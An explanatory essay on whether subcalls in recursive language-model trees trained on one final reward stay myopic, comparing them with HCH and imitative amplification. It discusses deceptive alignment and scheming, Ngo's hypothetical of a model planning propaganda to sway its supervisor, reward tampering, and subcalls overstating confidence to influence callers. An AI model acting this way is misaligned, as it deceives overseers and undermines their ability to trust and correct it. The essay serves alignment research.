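# Do subcalls in a recursive language-model tree stay short-sighted when all are trained on one final reward?

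## Recursive language-model trees and the bounded helpers of HCH

A recursive language model answers a question by writing short programs that call fresh copies of the model on pieces of the material. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced the method in *Recursive Language Models* because a language model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and its answers often get worse well before the window is full.

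The calls that go into one answer form a tree. Alignment researchers have been thinking about a similar tree, called HCH, since 2016. In this imagined setup, a person answers a question with help from copies of that person, each of whom has helpers too. Some researchers expected such a tree to be safe because every helper does a small job and has no reason to consider anything beyond it. Whether the same holds for a tree of language-model calls depends a good deal on how developers train the calls.

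### One question, many calls

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a 500-page supply contract lets the supplier end the deal if another company takes over the buyer. At 500 words a page, the contract has 250,000 words, or about 330,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). GPT-5 could take in only 272,000 tokens when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

A recursive language model never loads the contract into its window. The software around the model stores the text as a variable in a Python session, which stays open between steps. The first call to the model, the root, receives only a short description of that variable: how long the text is, how it begins, how to reach parts of it. (In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition even the lawyer's question sits inside the stored text. The variant in Prime Intellect's *Recursive Language Models* (2026), the work of a company that trains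 its own models, puts the question straight into the root's window and keeps only the bulky material outside.)

The root then works in rounds. In each round it writes code, the session runs the code, and the root sees a clipped sample of the printed output. Here it might print the first few thousand characters, find a table of contents, and write a line that splits the text at every main heading into, say, sixty sections. It then writes a loop that builds a prompt for each section and sends it to the model as a new call with an empty history. The prompt might be an instruction to quote any clause on termination or change of ownership, followed by the section's text. Each of these sixty calls is a subcall. It reads its prompt, writes a reply and ends, and the session stores the reply as a string in a list.

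Now suppose one reply quotes clause 41, which lets the supplier terminate on a "change of control", and Schedule 9 defines that term over forty pages. The root can pass Schedule 9 to a subcall that opens its own Python session, splits up the schedule and makes further calls. Zhang and colleagues gave their models two functions for making subcalls. `llm_query` makes a single plain call, and `rlm_query` starts a full recursive run, or makes a plain call if the tree has reached its depth limit. When the root has what it needs, it assigns an answer to a variable named `Final`. The loop then stops, and the lawyer reads that the supplier can terminate within ninety days of the takeover, unless the new parent company guarantees the buyer's debts.

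Every call in this process is a node of the tree, and a node that makes no further calls is a leaf. Nodes exchange only text, and only a little of it, so the leaf that was given clause 41 had none of the other fifty-nine sections in its context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) builds the same limit into its formal model, where the parent receives only the child's answer and none of its scratch work.

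The caller, though, controls how much information a subcall gets about the larger task. Several worked examples in Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the model paste the user's original question into each subcall, and one also pastes in the notes gathered so far. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which trains trees of this kind, the model itself determines when to delegate, what to ask for, what form the reply should take and how to combine the replies.

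Subcalls improve scores on dense material. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests, OOLONG-Pairs, asks questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 on it. With the Python session but no subcalls it scored 43.9, with one layer of subcalls 58.0, and with a depth limit of three 76.0. Results on other tests were less consistent. On a multiple-choice test about code repositories, for example, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66 without subcalls and 56 with one layer of them. To save money, Zhang and colleagues sent the GPT-5 runs' subcalls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so those trees were not strictly made of copies of one model. Prime Intellect describes its subcalls as fresh instances of the model that makes them, and only a tree like that comes close to HCH.

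### HCH and imitative amplification

HCH is a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it as a way to define what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person can manage. In HCH, a person can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. The person can therefore consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, forming a tree of people. With ten questions each and ten levels, the tree would contain 1,111,111,111 people.

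In HCH, the person at the top cannot read the 500-page contract in the time allowed, so they ask a copy about each section. The copy answers if the question is simple and splits it further if it isn't. The questions have to get smaller at each level. If everyone passes their question on unchanged, the tree never ends and nobody does any work. If questions loop back to earlier ones, more than one set of answers can satisfy the definition, including bad ones.

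Nobody can run HCH, but a developer can train a model towards it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sets out the method, imitative amplification. Take a model M and let Amp(M) stand for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. Train M to imitate Amp(M). The improved M makes for a better Amp(M), so train again, and keep going:

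M_(n+1) ≈ Amp(M_n)

If the process converges, it converges to a model M where M = Amp(M), so M answers as the human would with access to M. This is the definition of HCH. Hubinger notes that a model fully reaches this point only with unlimited data, size and training time.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had already built a small version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). One of their motivating examples is close to the lawyer's problem. A human is asked about the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. The human looks at small parts of the document and breaks the question down until each piece depends on isolated facts.

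In each training cycle, the human splits a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the human combines the results into an overall answer. A second model learns to predict what the human would do, which spares the human most of the work. The main model then learns to produce the overall answer directly, through ordinary supervised learning. At first its answers are random, so it can learn only what the human could have answered without help. The human can then use those answers to build slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. No one scores answers as correct at any point in the cycle, so the only standard is how the human combines the model's answers.

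Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in the human's place. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the true answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of sample decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. So the cycle can be stable, at least on problems with a known method for splitting them. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

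Amplification uses the tree only during training. The finished model answers in a single pass and may well use shortcuts that ignore the decomposition. A recursive language model runs its tree every time it answers a question, which makes it, at least in structure, a more literal HCH than the model amplification was supposed to produce.

### Why a tree of helpers looked safe

Much of the hope for HCH rested on having humans at the nodes. In Hubinger's account, the limit of the process consists entirely of humans, whom developers can choose and instruct. Any pressure towards one answer over another should then come from human judgement. It also helps that each helper has little room to plan. A helper given eight pages of a contract, for example, answers one question about them and never learns what happened to the answer.

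Imitation training also holds the model to a fixed standard. It scores each reply by how closely it resembles what the person would have said, with no extra credit for what happens after someone reads it. Hubinger calls a model that works to such a standard myopic (the word has other senses too) and contrasts it with a model that chooses its outputs for their consequences.

His example of the second kind is modest. During amplification, a model whose task is to predict a person might give that person simpler and less useful answers, because someone who receives simple answers is easier to predict. Its answers would then depend on their effect on the person as well as on the question.

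Supporters did not consider any of this a proof. Hubinger grants that the people in the tree could carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. Large groups of sensible people regularly do things that no member would have chosen alone, and a billion copies of one person would share that person's blind spots. A helper fooled by a misleading argument could also pass it up the tree in its answer. But supporters could reason about the system's parts, since everyone knows roughly what a person does when asked a short question.

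### From imitation to rewards for outcomes

Imitation needs something to imitate. Outcome reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the end result.

To train the contract reader this way, a developer collects contracts and questions whose answers lawyers have already settled. The model attempts each question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The developer marks each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average mark for that question to get each attempt's advantage. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The developer then adjusts the model's weights so that the outputs in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

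A final reward doesn't identify which step made an attempt succeed. If an attempt succeeds by luck despite a mistake, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else in the attempt. Over many attempts, training tends to remove such mistakes because they also appear in failed attempts. The method is crude, but the developer only needs a reliable score for the final result, and training can reward a solution that no demonstrator would have thought of.

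Even the early work on amplification allowed for training on rewards. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the human assisted by helpers, then training the model to maximise it. Hubinger was uncertain whether imitation alone gives a rich enough signal for efficient learning. Language models still begin by imitating a huge amount of human text, but developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of the later improvement, especially in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

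One possible explanation is that models trained on nearly everything people have written still reasoned too poorly for repeated amplification to improve them much. This is a conjecture, and the obstacle could instead be human reasoning itself, or a limit on how far anyone can get by thinking without new evidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained one small model to copy a larger model's work at the root of a recursive tree and another by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and they called for training on a much larger scale. Prime Intellect found that GPT-5-mini solved fewer maths problems inside the recursive setup than outside it, even though the model could do everything there that it could do in the ordinary setup. The company blamed habits the model had formed with ordinary Python tools and expects training to close the gap. It plans to train models end to end with reinforcement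 learning to manage their own context, and hopes for agents that can handle tasks lasting weeks or months.

For such a tree the obvious thing to reward is the final answer. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, explain why: one can check a research answer or run tests on a piece of code, but the subtasks that a model invents along the way rarely come with a correct answer to check against. The score for the root's final answer is the root reward, and the simplest scheme is to give that score to every node, which makes it a shared reward. (Some developers, Lyu and colleagues among them, score the nodes separately.)

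### The argument against carrying the safety case over

A tree trained on a shared reward has the same structure as HCH, but nobody compares a subcall's reply with what a person would have said. One can argue from this that an earlier reason for trusting the tree no longer applies, though this would not show that the tree is dangerous. The argument draws on reinforcement learning, the study of cooperating agents and the alignment literature, and no one seems to have published its steps together.

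1. Training reinforces each subcall by the root reward. The subcall that read clause 41 gains or loses according to whether the lawyer got the right answer in the end.
2. Training therefore favours outputs by their effect on the final answer, including effects that pass through the caller. If the root tends to skip over hedged replies, a subcall can do better by sounding surer than the clause warrants.
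3. The nodes share weights and one payoff, so they adapt to one another. The way the model asks and the way it answers change together. Lyu and colleagues guard against a small case of this: when one model both writes the marking criteria for a subtask and carries the subtask out, rewarding both through the task's outcome could push up the marks without improving the work.
4. Units that training selects jointly for one payoff are best described as one agent, and the horizon of that agent is the whole tree.

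Conclusion: the safety case that rested on independent, bounded helpers lapses.

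## What it means for a subcall to be myopic

The helpers in HCH looked safe partly because they were bounded. Researchers use "bounded" and "myopic" for four different limits, and a subcall can have some of them without the others. The subcall that read clause 41 of the supply contract will serve as the example.

- It had limited information, because it saw only its own section of the contract.
- It had a limited task, which was to quote any clause on termination or change of ownership.
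- It may have had a limited credit horizon. A call's credit horizon is the set of later events whose value can change how strongly training reinforces the call's output. When that set ends with the output itself, or with the subtask, the training is myopic.
- It may have had limited concern. A model with limited concern does not choose its outputs for their effects beyond its own subtask, however developers trained it. This property is myopic cognition.

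A developer can check what information and task a subcall was given by reading its prompt, and can check its credit horizon by reading the training code. Limited concern depends on how the model arrives at its outputs, so a developer has to infer it from the model's behaviour or internals.

It is also the hardest of the four to define. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has argued against myopic training, complains that nobody has ever specified "myopic thinking" very well. Hubinger's working definition is that a model thinks myopically if its goal concerns only its own output, and not what the output goes on to do in the world. He admits that this is still loose. (Even "myopic training" has at least three conflicting definitions, by his count.)

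### Each limit without the others

Any one of these limits can hold without the other three. For example, a pension-fund manager with ten minutes and one page of figures has very little information, but her task is to run the whole fund, her pay depends on its value in thirty years, and she wants the pensioners to do well.

A proofreader asked to correct the spelling in one chapter has a narrow task. He may still have read the whole book and the publisher's sales plan, earn a share of the royalties, and badly want the book to sell. If so, he might be tempted to change more than the spelling.

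*Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), illustrates a short credit horizon with a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal may earn just as much reward in training. It would then plan beyond the ten minutes, even though nothing that happened after them ever changed its weights. The model could also have a full map and be free to choose its actions, so neither its information nor its task need be narrow. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected for effects a trillion years away but has produced some people who plan for them.

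A model's concern can also be limited when its information, instructions and reward are all broad. Imagine a clerk who can open every file in the company, has instructions to do whatever helps the business, and gets a yearly bonus based on profit. He answers each letter as well as he can and never thinks about profit. Similarly, training that rewards distant results could produce a model that just does each piece of work well, because good pieces of work tend to add up to good results.

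### The helper and the model that copies her

The person in HCH who reads one part of the contract has little information and a narrow task, but nothing limits what she cares about. She knows the question was asked for a reason, and she may guess what it is. If her clause seems like it could prevent a takeover, she might add a warning that nobody asked for, or word her answer so that a hurried reader won't misuse it. Supporters of HCH could hardly object to this, since they were counting on human judgement.

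Nobody trains her, so she has no credit horizon. The training of the model that copies her is myopic, because it only compares the model's reply with hers. If she would add the warning, training makes the model more likely to add it too, whether or not the warning helps anyone. A model can therefore learn to write answers that show concern for an outcome even though no outcome has affected its weights.

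In Hubinger's example, a model simplifies its answers to make a person easier to predict. Its credit horizon is short, since each comparison in training ends with a single reply, but it selects answers to improve its scores on later replies too.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Ngo calls training myopic when it counts only the reward for the agent's next step. Imitation is a special case, in which the reward is how closely the agent matches its teacher. An agent trained this way learns little of use unless the immediate reward includes an estimate of where each action will lead. So Ngo pictures a supervisor who gives each action *a* in a situation *s* a score, M(s, a), before anything else happens.

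This is much harder than waiting for results. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, developers only had to check who won each game. Ngo estimates that if they had needed to understand the merits of every move in advance, the program would have arrived years or decades later.

He then argues that the extra work need not make the agent any less far-sighted. Suppose a developer could use an ordinary reward R for long-horizon training. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted a little at each step. A supervisor who could calculate Q* could use it as the myopic score. The myopic agent would then have to work out which action has the highest Q*, just as an agent trained on R in the ordinary way would. If that takes planning, both agents will benefit from learning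 to plan.

The conversion also runs the other way. For any myopic score M, one can construct a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under long-horizon training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount. Say a supervisor gives an email a score of 10, the best action after it would score 8, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the email is then 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The agent receives 2.8 now and can still earn a discounted 7.2 later, which adds up to the supervisor's score of 10.

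The formula proves only which behaviour is best under each scheme, and a real training run may find something else. It also works for a score that assigns random numbers to actions, and nobody would expect an agent trained on that score to make dangerous long-term plans just because an equivalent reward exists. Ngo himself points out that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its own training.

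An agent that can influence a human supervisor breaks that condition, and many people hoped that myopic training would help in exactly this case. Ngo answers with a hypothetical in which developers train a model to write bestsellers but let it produce only one paragraph at a time, so that it has no room to manipulate anyone. The model plans a whole novel that is good but full of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor reads the opening paragraph and, to judge how promising it is, has to predict the paragraphs that would follow, including the propaganda. Her own prediction sways her a little, she scores the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the model's habit of planning to manipulate her.

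Ngo thinks a supervisor whose predictions were too rough for future propaganda to influence her couldn't train a very capable agent. To reward an agent for making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, for example, she must know months ahead which ones the rocket will need. If she could predict that, he thinks she could probably also predict propaganda in enough detail to be influenced by it.

He does allow that the two kinds of training would differ if an agent could tamper directly with its reward signal. Long-horizon training would teach the agent to seek out opportunities to tamper, while myopic training would teach it only to use those that came up. He doesn't put much weight on this, because he doubts that an agent would discover such tampering by accident. An agent that managed it would probably have intended to from the start, and its intentions would then be the real problem.

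Ngo's argument is about supervisors good enough to train highly capable agents, and no experiment has tested it at that level. There is some evidence that short-sighted training helps in more modest settings. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combined short-sighted training with a supervisor's far-sighted approval, which prevented some multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning caused.

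### Imitation, approval and what goes on inside the model

Hubinger replies that the novelist story doesn't work for imitation. Suppose the supervisor writes her own opening paragraph, perhaps thinking hard about what it will lead to, and training scores the model by how closely its paragraph matches hers. The model's plans for chapter ten can't raise its score, because nobody judges whether the model's paragraph is good or considers what it will lead to.

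Approval requires a human to read and score the model's output, so the output can influence the score. Ngo suggested that the overseer could correct her earlier judgements, as one can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience took it. Hubinger objects that this turns imitation into approval, so amplification is no longer guaranteed to converge to HCH, even in theory.

Ngo found the point about imitation reasonable, but didn't expect imitation to keep up with other ways of training capable models. Developers have since relied on reinforcement learning, which fits his expectation.

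The two of them disagree less than they seem to, because Hubinger cares much more about myopic cognition than about myopic training. He values myopic cognition as a way to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A model whose goal covers only its present answer has nothing to gain from this deception.

A model's cognition can differ from what its training was meant to produce. For example, a game-playing agent might have an odd habit, such as spinning around before it opens a door. A model that aims to copy the agent will spin around too, but one that has learned to aim for a high score in the game won't. The two might behave almost identically during training, so a developer who wanted the first might get the second.

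Neither Hubinger nor Ngo believes that myopic training reliably produces myopic cognition. Hubinger also finds it plausible that long-horizon training could produce a myopic model, and Ngo expects it could do so at least as well as myopic training. If they are right, a model's credit horizon isn't enough to tell us what the model cares about. Supporters of HCH then can't be sure that myopic training has produced a myopic model, and critics of recursive language models can't conclude from the shared reward alone that the subcalls care about the whole tree.

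### A short-sighted copy of a far-sighted process

Hubinger later sketched a plan for building powerful models that are myopic and so never have a reason to deceive anyone. One version would imitate HCH. It would do well on problems that need long-range thinking, such as running a company, because HCH would.

Critics of the plan thought that a system with the ability to do the task would also be far-sighted. For example, to design a molecular machine that must keep working for days, a system has to account for how each part will affect the machine hours later, even if every component of the system is short-sighted. Transistors don't represent the future either, but computers made of them can plan ahead. The critics thought the imitator would either be too crude to reproduce the useful planning or reproduce it along with whatever made it dangerous.

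Some researchers have argued that a model that can reason about distant effects will by default develop goals involving them, and will then have a motive to deceive people who might interfere.

Hubinger agrees that any competitive myopic model would have to understand long-term reasoning thoroughly, and that such a model may well acquire long-term goals by default, but he denies that it must. In his view, myopia depends on the purpose of the reasoning. A translator working on a general's war memoirs has to follow the strategy to get the words right, but she isn't trying to win the war. Similarly, a model could reason about the distant future only to produce the answer that HCH would give.

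This works only if the process being copied is honest, because a faithful copy of a dishonest process will also be dishonest. Hubinger therefore proposes copying something trustworthy, and he thinks HCH would qualify.

He also grants that training a model to imitate HCH would probably not be enough. The model would likely end up with some other goal that happens to lead to similar answers. His plan is therefore for developers to check that the model is myopic early in training, before it is capable of deception, and then use a training method that keeps it myopic. Both steps depend on tools that did not exist when he wrote, and he guessed that the checking would be the hardest part of the plan.

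Hubinger points to LCDT as a proof of concept. It is a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its choices have no effect on what other agents do. A subcall that followed this rule would treat its caller's behaviour as fixed, so it would have no reason to word a reply to sway the caller. One critic agreed that the rule removes the bad incentives but expected it to leave the agent too broken to be useful, since the agent would also reason badly about any agents inside its own simulations. Hubinger doesn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT.

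His answer shows at most that a model could reason far ahead while having short-sighted goals. Neither side had experiments to settle whether training would produce such a model.

The translator defence is also harder to make for a tree trained on the root reward, because its subcalls have no person to copy. If a subcall learns to think about what its caller will do with a reply, it learns this because such thinking raised the score of the final answer. The reasoning might still serve only to produce a good reply, but the subcall isn't imitating a trusted person who reasons only for that purpose.

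### How far ahead training looks

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" to describe the time horizon of a training process. His "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming stretch of activity that ends with a reward and that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user.

The incentivised episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, this span can't exceed six months, because later events couldn't have changed the weights, and it may be far shorter. Carlsmith counts an event as within the span only if it occurs and then affects the update. A supervisor's forecast of the event doesn't extend the span, even if the forecast is very good, so a far-sighted supervisor can train a model on short episodes.

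What developers call an episode doesn't determine how long the span is. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's agent gets 11 points for being selfish and 10 for being generous. If yesterday's agent was selfish, today's agent gets 1 point for being selfish and 0 for being generous. Either way, today's agent gets one more point by being selfish. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith describes, found that simple policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that got more reward than expected, learn to be selfish here.

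Q-learning, another common method, sometimes fails to produce a myopic agent. In one of Krueger and colleagues' comparisons, three agents trained by Q-learning became selfish and two were generous almost 90 per cent of the time. The method keeps a running average of what each action has earned. An agent that is usually generous mostly acts on days that follow a generous day, so its average for generosity includes many of those 10-point gifts. The algorithm can therefore end up favouring an action whose benefit arrives the next day, even though it is designed to ignore all future rewards.

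Language-model pretraining is a case closer to the tree. The model learns to predict the next token, but its computation at one token is also available when it predicts later ones, and training adjusts that computation to improve the later predictions too. So although each prediction could naturally be called an episode, the model has an incentive to look beyond the next token, as Carlsmith warns.

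It would be the same mistake to treat a subcall as the whole incentivised episode because it starts with an empty history, does one job and ends with a reply. Under a shared reward, the reply's effect on training depends on the root's final answer. Say the subcall quotes clause 41 in the second minute of the run, the root answers the lawyer in the ninth, and the developer's software updates the weights in the tenth. The size and direction of the update from the subcall's words depend on the root's answer, and can also depend on everything in between that shaped it, such as whether the root used the quotation and which subcalls it made next. So this subcall's intuitive episode is the call, but its incentivised episode is the rest of the tree's run. Carlsmith doesn't discuss recursive trees, but this follows from his definition and from how a shared reward works.

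The span ends when the developer scores the root's answer, so if that happens as soon as the answer appears, nothing the lawyer does with it next month can affect training. Ngo makes a similar point about debate, a proposed training method in which models argue before a judge and learn from the final verdict. Debaters have an incentive to plan several arguments ahead, but he still calls their training myopic because it never rewards them for what happens in the wider world. In that sense, one could call a tree that only answers questions myopic as a whole, even when none of its subcalls are. The description would fit less well if the tree acted in the world for weeks before anyone scored it.

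Developers could also build a tree without giving its subcalls this longer span. Carlsmith suggests that developers may pursue long-term goals with agents built from models that were never trained directly on whether the agent succeeds. The GPT-5 trees that Zhang and colleagues tested were of this kind, because GPT-5 was not trained as a recursive model. A shared reward, by contrast, trains each subcall directly on whether the whole tree succeeds.

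### From a longer credit horizon to wider concern

Of the four limits, a shared reward directly removes only the credit horizon, and this is true by definition, so it doesn't need an experiment.

The loss of limited concern is an inference, and it needs an explanation of how a longer horizon changes the model's goals. The best explanation Carlsmith can offer is that a model trained on longer episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences. It builds better models of those consequences and forms habits of attention that a long-range goal could later use. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. He describes part of his reasoning as a hazy intuition that he doesn't know how to justify.

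He also compares episodes of a few minutes with episodes of a month or a year, while the tree that answers the lawyer may finish in ten minutes. But a subcall loses its limited concern once the model starts choosing replies for their effect on the final answer, even if the model has no goal that outlasts the tree. Under a shared reward, those effects fall within the span that training directly rewards. It is therefore easier to infer that a subcall will lose its limited concern than that a model will become one of Carlsmith's schemers. This is still an inference, because a model might also earn the root reward by doing each subtask well and looking no further, like the clerk with his letters.

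Switching to one final reward doesn't change the subcall's prompt, so the subcall still has limited information and a limited task. But that reward also trains the caller that writes the prompt, so how narrow later prompts are will depend partly on how the model learns to write them.

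## How the final reward reaches a subcall during training

The first step of the argument is that training reinforces each subcall by the root reward. Standard reinforcement learning mathematics shows that this holds for every subcall in the tree, provided the developer trains them all, but that the effect is very faint for most of them.

### One multiplier for every node

The derivation needs a few symbols:

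- *x* is the task, here the contract and the lawyer's question.
- *T* is the whole tree of calls that the model makes in one attempt at the task.
- *v* is a node of the tree, with v = 0 for the root.
- c_v is the text that node *v* reads, and y_v is the text it writes.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(y_v | c_v) is the probability that a model with those weights writes y_v after reading c_v.
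- R(T) is the root reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

(The root reads and writes in several rounds, so its probability is really a product over rounds, each given what the root had read by then. The same goes for any subcall that opens its own Python session.)

The probability of a whole tree is the product of its nodes' probabilities, times the probability of anything the model doesn't control, such as what a web search returns. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

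log p_θ(T | x) = Σ_v log π_θ(y_v | c_v) + a term that does not depend on θ

The developer wants to raise J(θ), the average root reward over all the trees the model might produce. Each tree contributes its probability times its reward, and only the probability depends on the weights. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

∇J(θ) = E[ R(T) · Σ_v ∇ log π_θ(y_v | c_v) ]

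Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight, and E is an average over trees. Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make one node's text more likely.

The developer can subtract a baseline *b* from the reward, such as the average mark of the other attempts at the same question. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible trees add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so whatever the baseline adds in some trees it takes away in others. Writing A(T) = R(T) − b for the advantage,

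∇J(θ) = E[ A(T) · Σ_v ∇ log π_θ(y_v | c_v) ]

(If the average includes the attempt's own mark, as it did in the earlier example with eight attempts, every advantage shrinks by an eighth and nothing else changes.)

The sum has a term for every node *v*, but the advantage doesn't depend on *v*, so every node in an attempt gets the same advantage. In that example, every node in a successful attempt gets +0.75, including the subcall that quoted clause 41 and the one that read the delivery timetable and correctly reported nothing. Every node in a failed attempt gets −0.25, including those that did their work perfectly.

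No signal travels back through the text, because a subcall's prompt is a fixed string by the time the subcall reads it. The caller's decision to write the prompt that way appears in the caller's own term, with the same multiplier.

### One long run in separate windows

Now suppose a single model does the whole job in one long run, with no subcalls and a window large enough for everything. It writes tokens a_1, a_2 and so on, and before each token a_t it can read the full history h_t. The standard gradient for this run is

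∇J(θ) = E[ A · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

The tree's gradient takes the same form if one writes out all its tokens in the order the software generated them. A node's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so

∇J(θ) = E[ A · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | c_t) ]

where c_t is whatever was in that node's window when it wrote token *t*. (Subcalls that run at the same time have no natural order, but none of them reads another's text, so any order gives the same sum.)

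The only difference is that c_t replaces h_t. The same model still handles every step, but each subcall sees only what its caller passes to it instead of the full history. The model has less information at each step, but its reward still depends on the final answer.

This equivalence follows from the standard formula, so it needs no experiment. *Recursive Agent Optimization* also updates the model with a sum over the nodes of the tree, but it uses a separate reward for each node instead of the shared advantage here.

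Splitting up the run does make some tokens unusual. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) worked on search agents that summarise their own history to save space. They point out that a summary, unlike an ordinary action, changes what the agent can see later, and they compute the training signal for summary tokens separately. A subcall's reply has a similar role, because it is all the root will know about the subcall's section unless the root goes back to that section itself.

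### How faint the signal is

Every node gets the same multiplier in a given attempt, but over many attempts the pushes don't add up to the same thing. Let Q_v(y) be the average root reward when node *v* reads its prompt and writes the reply *y*. The average contribution of that node to the gradient is

E[ Σ_y Q_v(y) · ∇π_θ(y | c_v) ]

If every possible reply from a subcall leads to the same chance of success, for example because the root never uses the reply, Q_v is a constant and the sum is zero. Training still makes the sampled reply more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, but these changes cancel on average. The other subcalls are trained, on average, only on the part of the reward that their replies influenced.

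A training run is finite, though, so this influence has to stand out from chance. Suppose the tree succeeds 50 per cent of the time when the clause 41 subcall adds a caveat to its quotation, and 51 per cent of the time when it leaves the caveat out. It would take many attempts to detect that difference.

Each attempt ends in a 1 or a 0, so at a success rate near 50 per cent the variance of a single result is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If *n* attempts are split evenly between the two kinds of reply, the success rate in each half has a variance of 0.25 ÷ (n/2), or 0.5/n. The difference between the two rates has twice that variance, 1/n, so its standard error is 1/√n. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 attempts. If leaving out the caveat changed the success rate by 0.2 instead of 0.01, about 25 attempts would reduce the standard error to the size of the change.

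One standard error is a lenient standard, because when the true difference is only that large, the measured difference will have the wrong sign about one time in six. Requiring two standard errors raises the number of attempts needed to 40,000 and 100. The example also keeps these numbers low by splitting the replies evenly. If the subcall leaves out the caveat only one time in twenty, an effect of 0.01 needs about 53,000 attempts to reach one standard error, because the rarer reply limits the precision of the comparison.

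Zhang and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning for 150 steps with a batch size of 128 and four attempts per example. That comes to 19,200 attempts if the batch size is measured in attempts, or 76,800 if it is measured in examples, spread over many different problems in both cases.

Most of the contract's sixty sections contain nothing about takeovers. As long as the subcalls reading them don't invent a clause, the wording of their replies seems likely to change the final reward by only 0.01 or less. But if the subcall reading clause 41 missed it, that would probably ruin the answer. So the first premise can be exactly true of every node and still matter little for most leaves, because the root reward mainly trains the few subcalls that determine whether an attempt succeeds.

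Another difficulty is that the same subcall rarely occurs twice. Eight attempts at the lawyer's question all begin with the same root prompt, but the root may split the contract differently each time, so the leaves may all read different text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by independent researcher Chenchen Zhang (2026), describes a related problem with the caller's decision whether to create a helper. A developer can't isolate the effect of that decision from ordinary training runs unless the caller makes both choices from the same starting point in different runs, or the developer adds assumptions about what the other choice would have led to.

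Chenchen Zhang also describes the general problem and calls it "credit diffusion". When a long run ends in one reward and every decision gets an equal share of the credit, the signal for any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise as the run gets longer. The survey's argument is informal and gives no rate. The 1/√n rate above is only for the simplest case, with two kinds of reply and a pass-or-fail reward.

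However, the leaves share their weights, so training can pick up a habit they have in common even if it can't measure the effect of any single reply. Suppose each of the sixty subcalls decides separately whether to include a caveat, and each omission adds 0.01 to the chance of success. Each tree then offers sixty small comparisons, and the number of trees needed for the effect to equal one standard error falls from 10,000 to about 170. In a real contract the effects wouldn't all point the same way, because a caveat that confuses the root in one section may prevent a mistake in another. But a general tendency, such as sounding confident or keeping replies short, could receive a usable signal long before the wording of any particular reply did.

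Developers can also reduce the noise directly. One method, the counterfactual baseline, comes from research on teams of learning agents. It compares the team's result with the average result if one agent had acted differently and the others had acted as they did. This removes much of the luck outside that agent's control. The method is rarely applied to individual messages between language models. Of the 84 works that Chenchen Zhang collected, only one explicitly estimates credit this way. If the method became common, the first premise would be stronger, because developers would still be rewarding each subcall for its effect on the final answer, but would measure that effect more accurately.

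### Which nodes developers update

All of this assumes that the developer keeps every node's term in the sum. Several published systems leave most of them out.

Zhang and colleagues taught RLM-Qwen3-8B, their first model trained for recursive use, to imitate the root's rounds in attempts by a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They collected 2,250 attempts on 750 long-document tasks and discarded those that scored zero or ended after one round, which left 1,072. Each of the root's rounds became a separate training example, and the subcalls' outputs were never used as targets. They reasoned that leaf calls are essentially ordinary requests to a language model, so the hard part to learn is the root's job.

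The task scores therefore affected this training only by filtering out bad attempts, and nothing reinforced the subcalls' replies. If the same weights also answer the subcalls, training them to be a better root may well change those replies, but only as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in their second training run. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find and reproduce particular passages in documents of up to 64,000 tokens, and it improved on documents of up to a million tokens. They don't specify whether they updated the subcalls in this run or only the root, so we can't tell from it how they will train recursive models in future.

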